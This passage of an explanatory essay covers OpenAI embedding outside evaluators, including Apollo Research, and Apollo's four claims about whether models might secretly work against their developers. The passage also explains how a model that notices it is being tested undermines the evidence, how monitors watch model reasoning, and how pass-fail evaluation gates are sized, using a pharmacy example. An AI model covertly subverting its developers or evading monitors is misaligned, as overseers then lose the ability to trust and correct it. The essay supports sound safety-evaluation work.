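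OpenAI has begun to widen access to its work. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 16 November 2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four organisations that will examine that work from inside. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will get some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including training data, source code and unfinished models, and that the programme supports OpenAI's commitments under a voluntary White House accord.

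Apollo's assignment looks much like part of a safety case. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it has to assess four claims about whether models might secretly work against their developers:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model did reason its way to it, monitors would detect the reasoning.

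A benchmark could help support the second claim. The others need training records, logs of real use and tests of the monitors, which is why Apollo has to work inside the company. The four claims are partly independent, so the evidence from training still has some value if the model detects that it is being tested.

Apollo can publish its conclusions, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information. OpenAI can't request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects what readers can judge. Apollo can't publish what an employee told it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it separately. Critics say this falls well short of the "employee level" access Altman had promised. In Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report, Sydney Von Arx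 of the research group Nightingale objects that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI responds that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Von Arx's point about messages matters because a safety case contains what its authors decided to include. An assessor who reads how engineers discussed a failed test can discover what the safety case omits. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI has written that decisions about AI development should draw on evidence that outsiders can examine for themselves. The four organisations provide that evidence, but even full access would not let them stop a release, which remains OpenAI's decision.

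### Tests as minimum gates

An approver can combine fixed pass marks with safety cases. It sets a few tests that every system must pass, and reviews safety cases only for systems that pass them all. The safety case must then address everything the tests left out. OpenAI did something similar with Astra when it introduced what it calls a "mandatory alignment-evaluation gate" before wider use inside the company.

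Benchmarks are good at refuting claims of safety, and gates use them for that. Gates also save reviewers' time and prevent an eloquent safety case from excusing a plainly dangerous result. But people may start to treat the gate as the whole decision, especially when a release is late and the review is unfinished.

An approver has to choose carefully how many test cases a gate requires. Suppose the pharmacy's committee requires 3,000 replies to real customer emails without one dangerous answer. An assistant with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 has only a 5 per cent chance of passing. But an assistant with a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, which the committee would be happy with, fails 26 per cent of the time. With three such gates for different hazards, this second assistant would fail at least one 59 per cent of the time.

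A longer test that permits one failure is fairer. With about 4,740 replies and one dangerous answer allowed, the worse assistant still has a 5 per cent chance of passing, while the better one now fails only about 8 per cent of the time. Pharmacists would have to mark 1,740 more replies. The committee would also have to examine the permitted failure, since a fatal dose should not be accepted merely because the test allows one dangerous answer.

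| Gate | Chance of passing at 1 in 1,000 | Chance of passing at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3,000 replies, no failures allowed | 5% | 74% |
| 4,740 replies, one failure allowed | 5% | 92% |

The committee should decide before the test who can waive a gate and on what grounds. A waiver is sometimes justified, such as when a second pharmacist confirms a marking error. If the manager responsible for the launch date can grant a waiver alone, the gate will be waived when it is most needed. The pharmacy could require its chief pharmacist's agreement and publish each waiver with the reasons for it.
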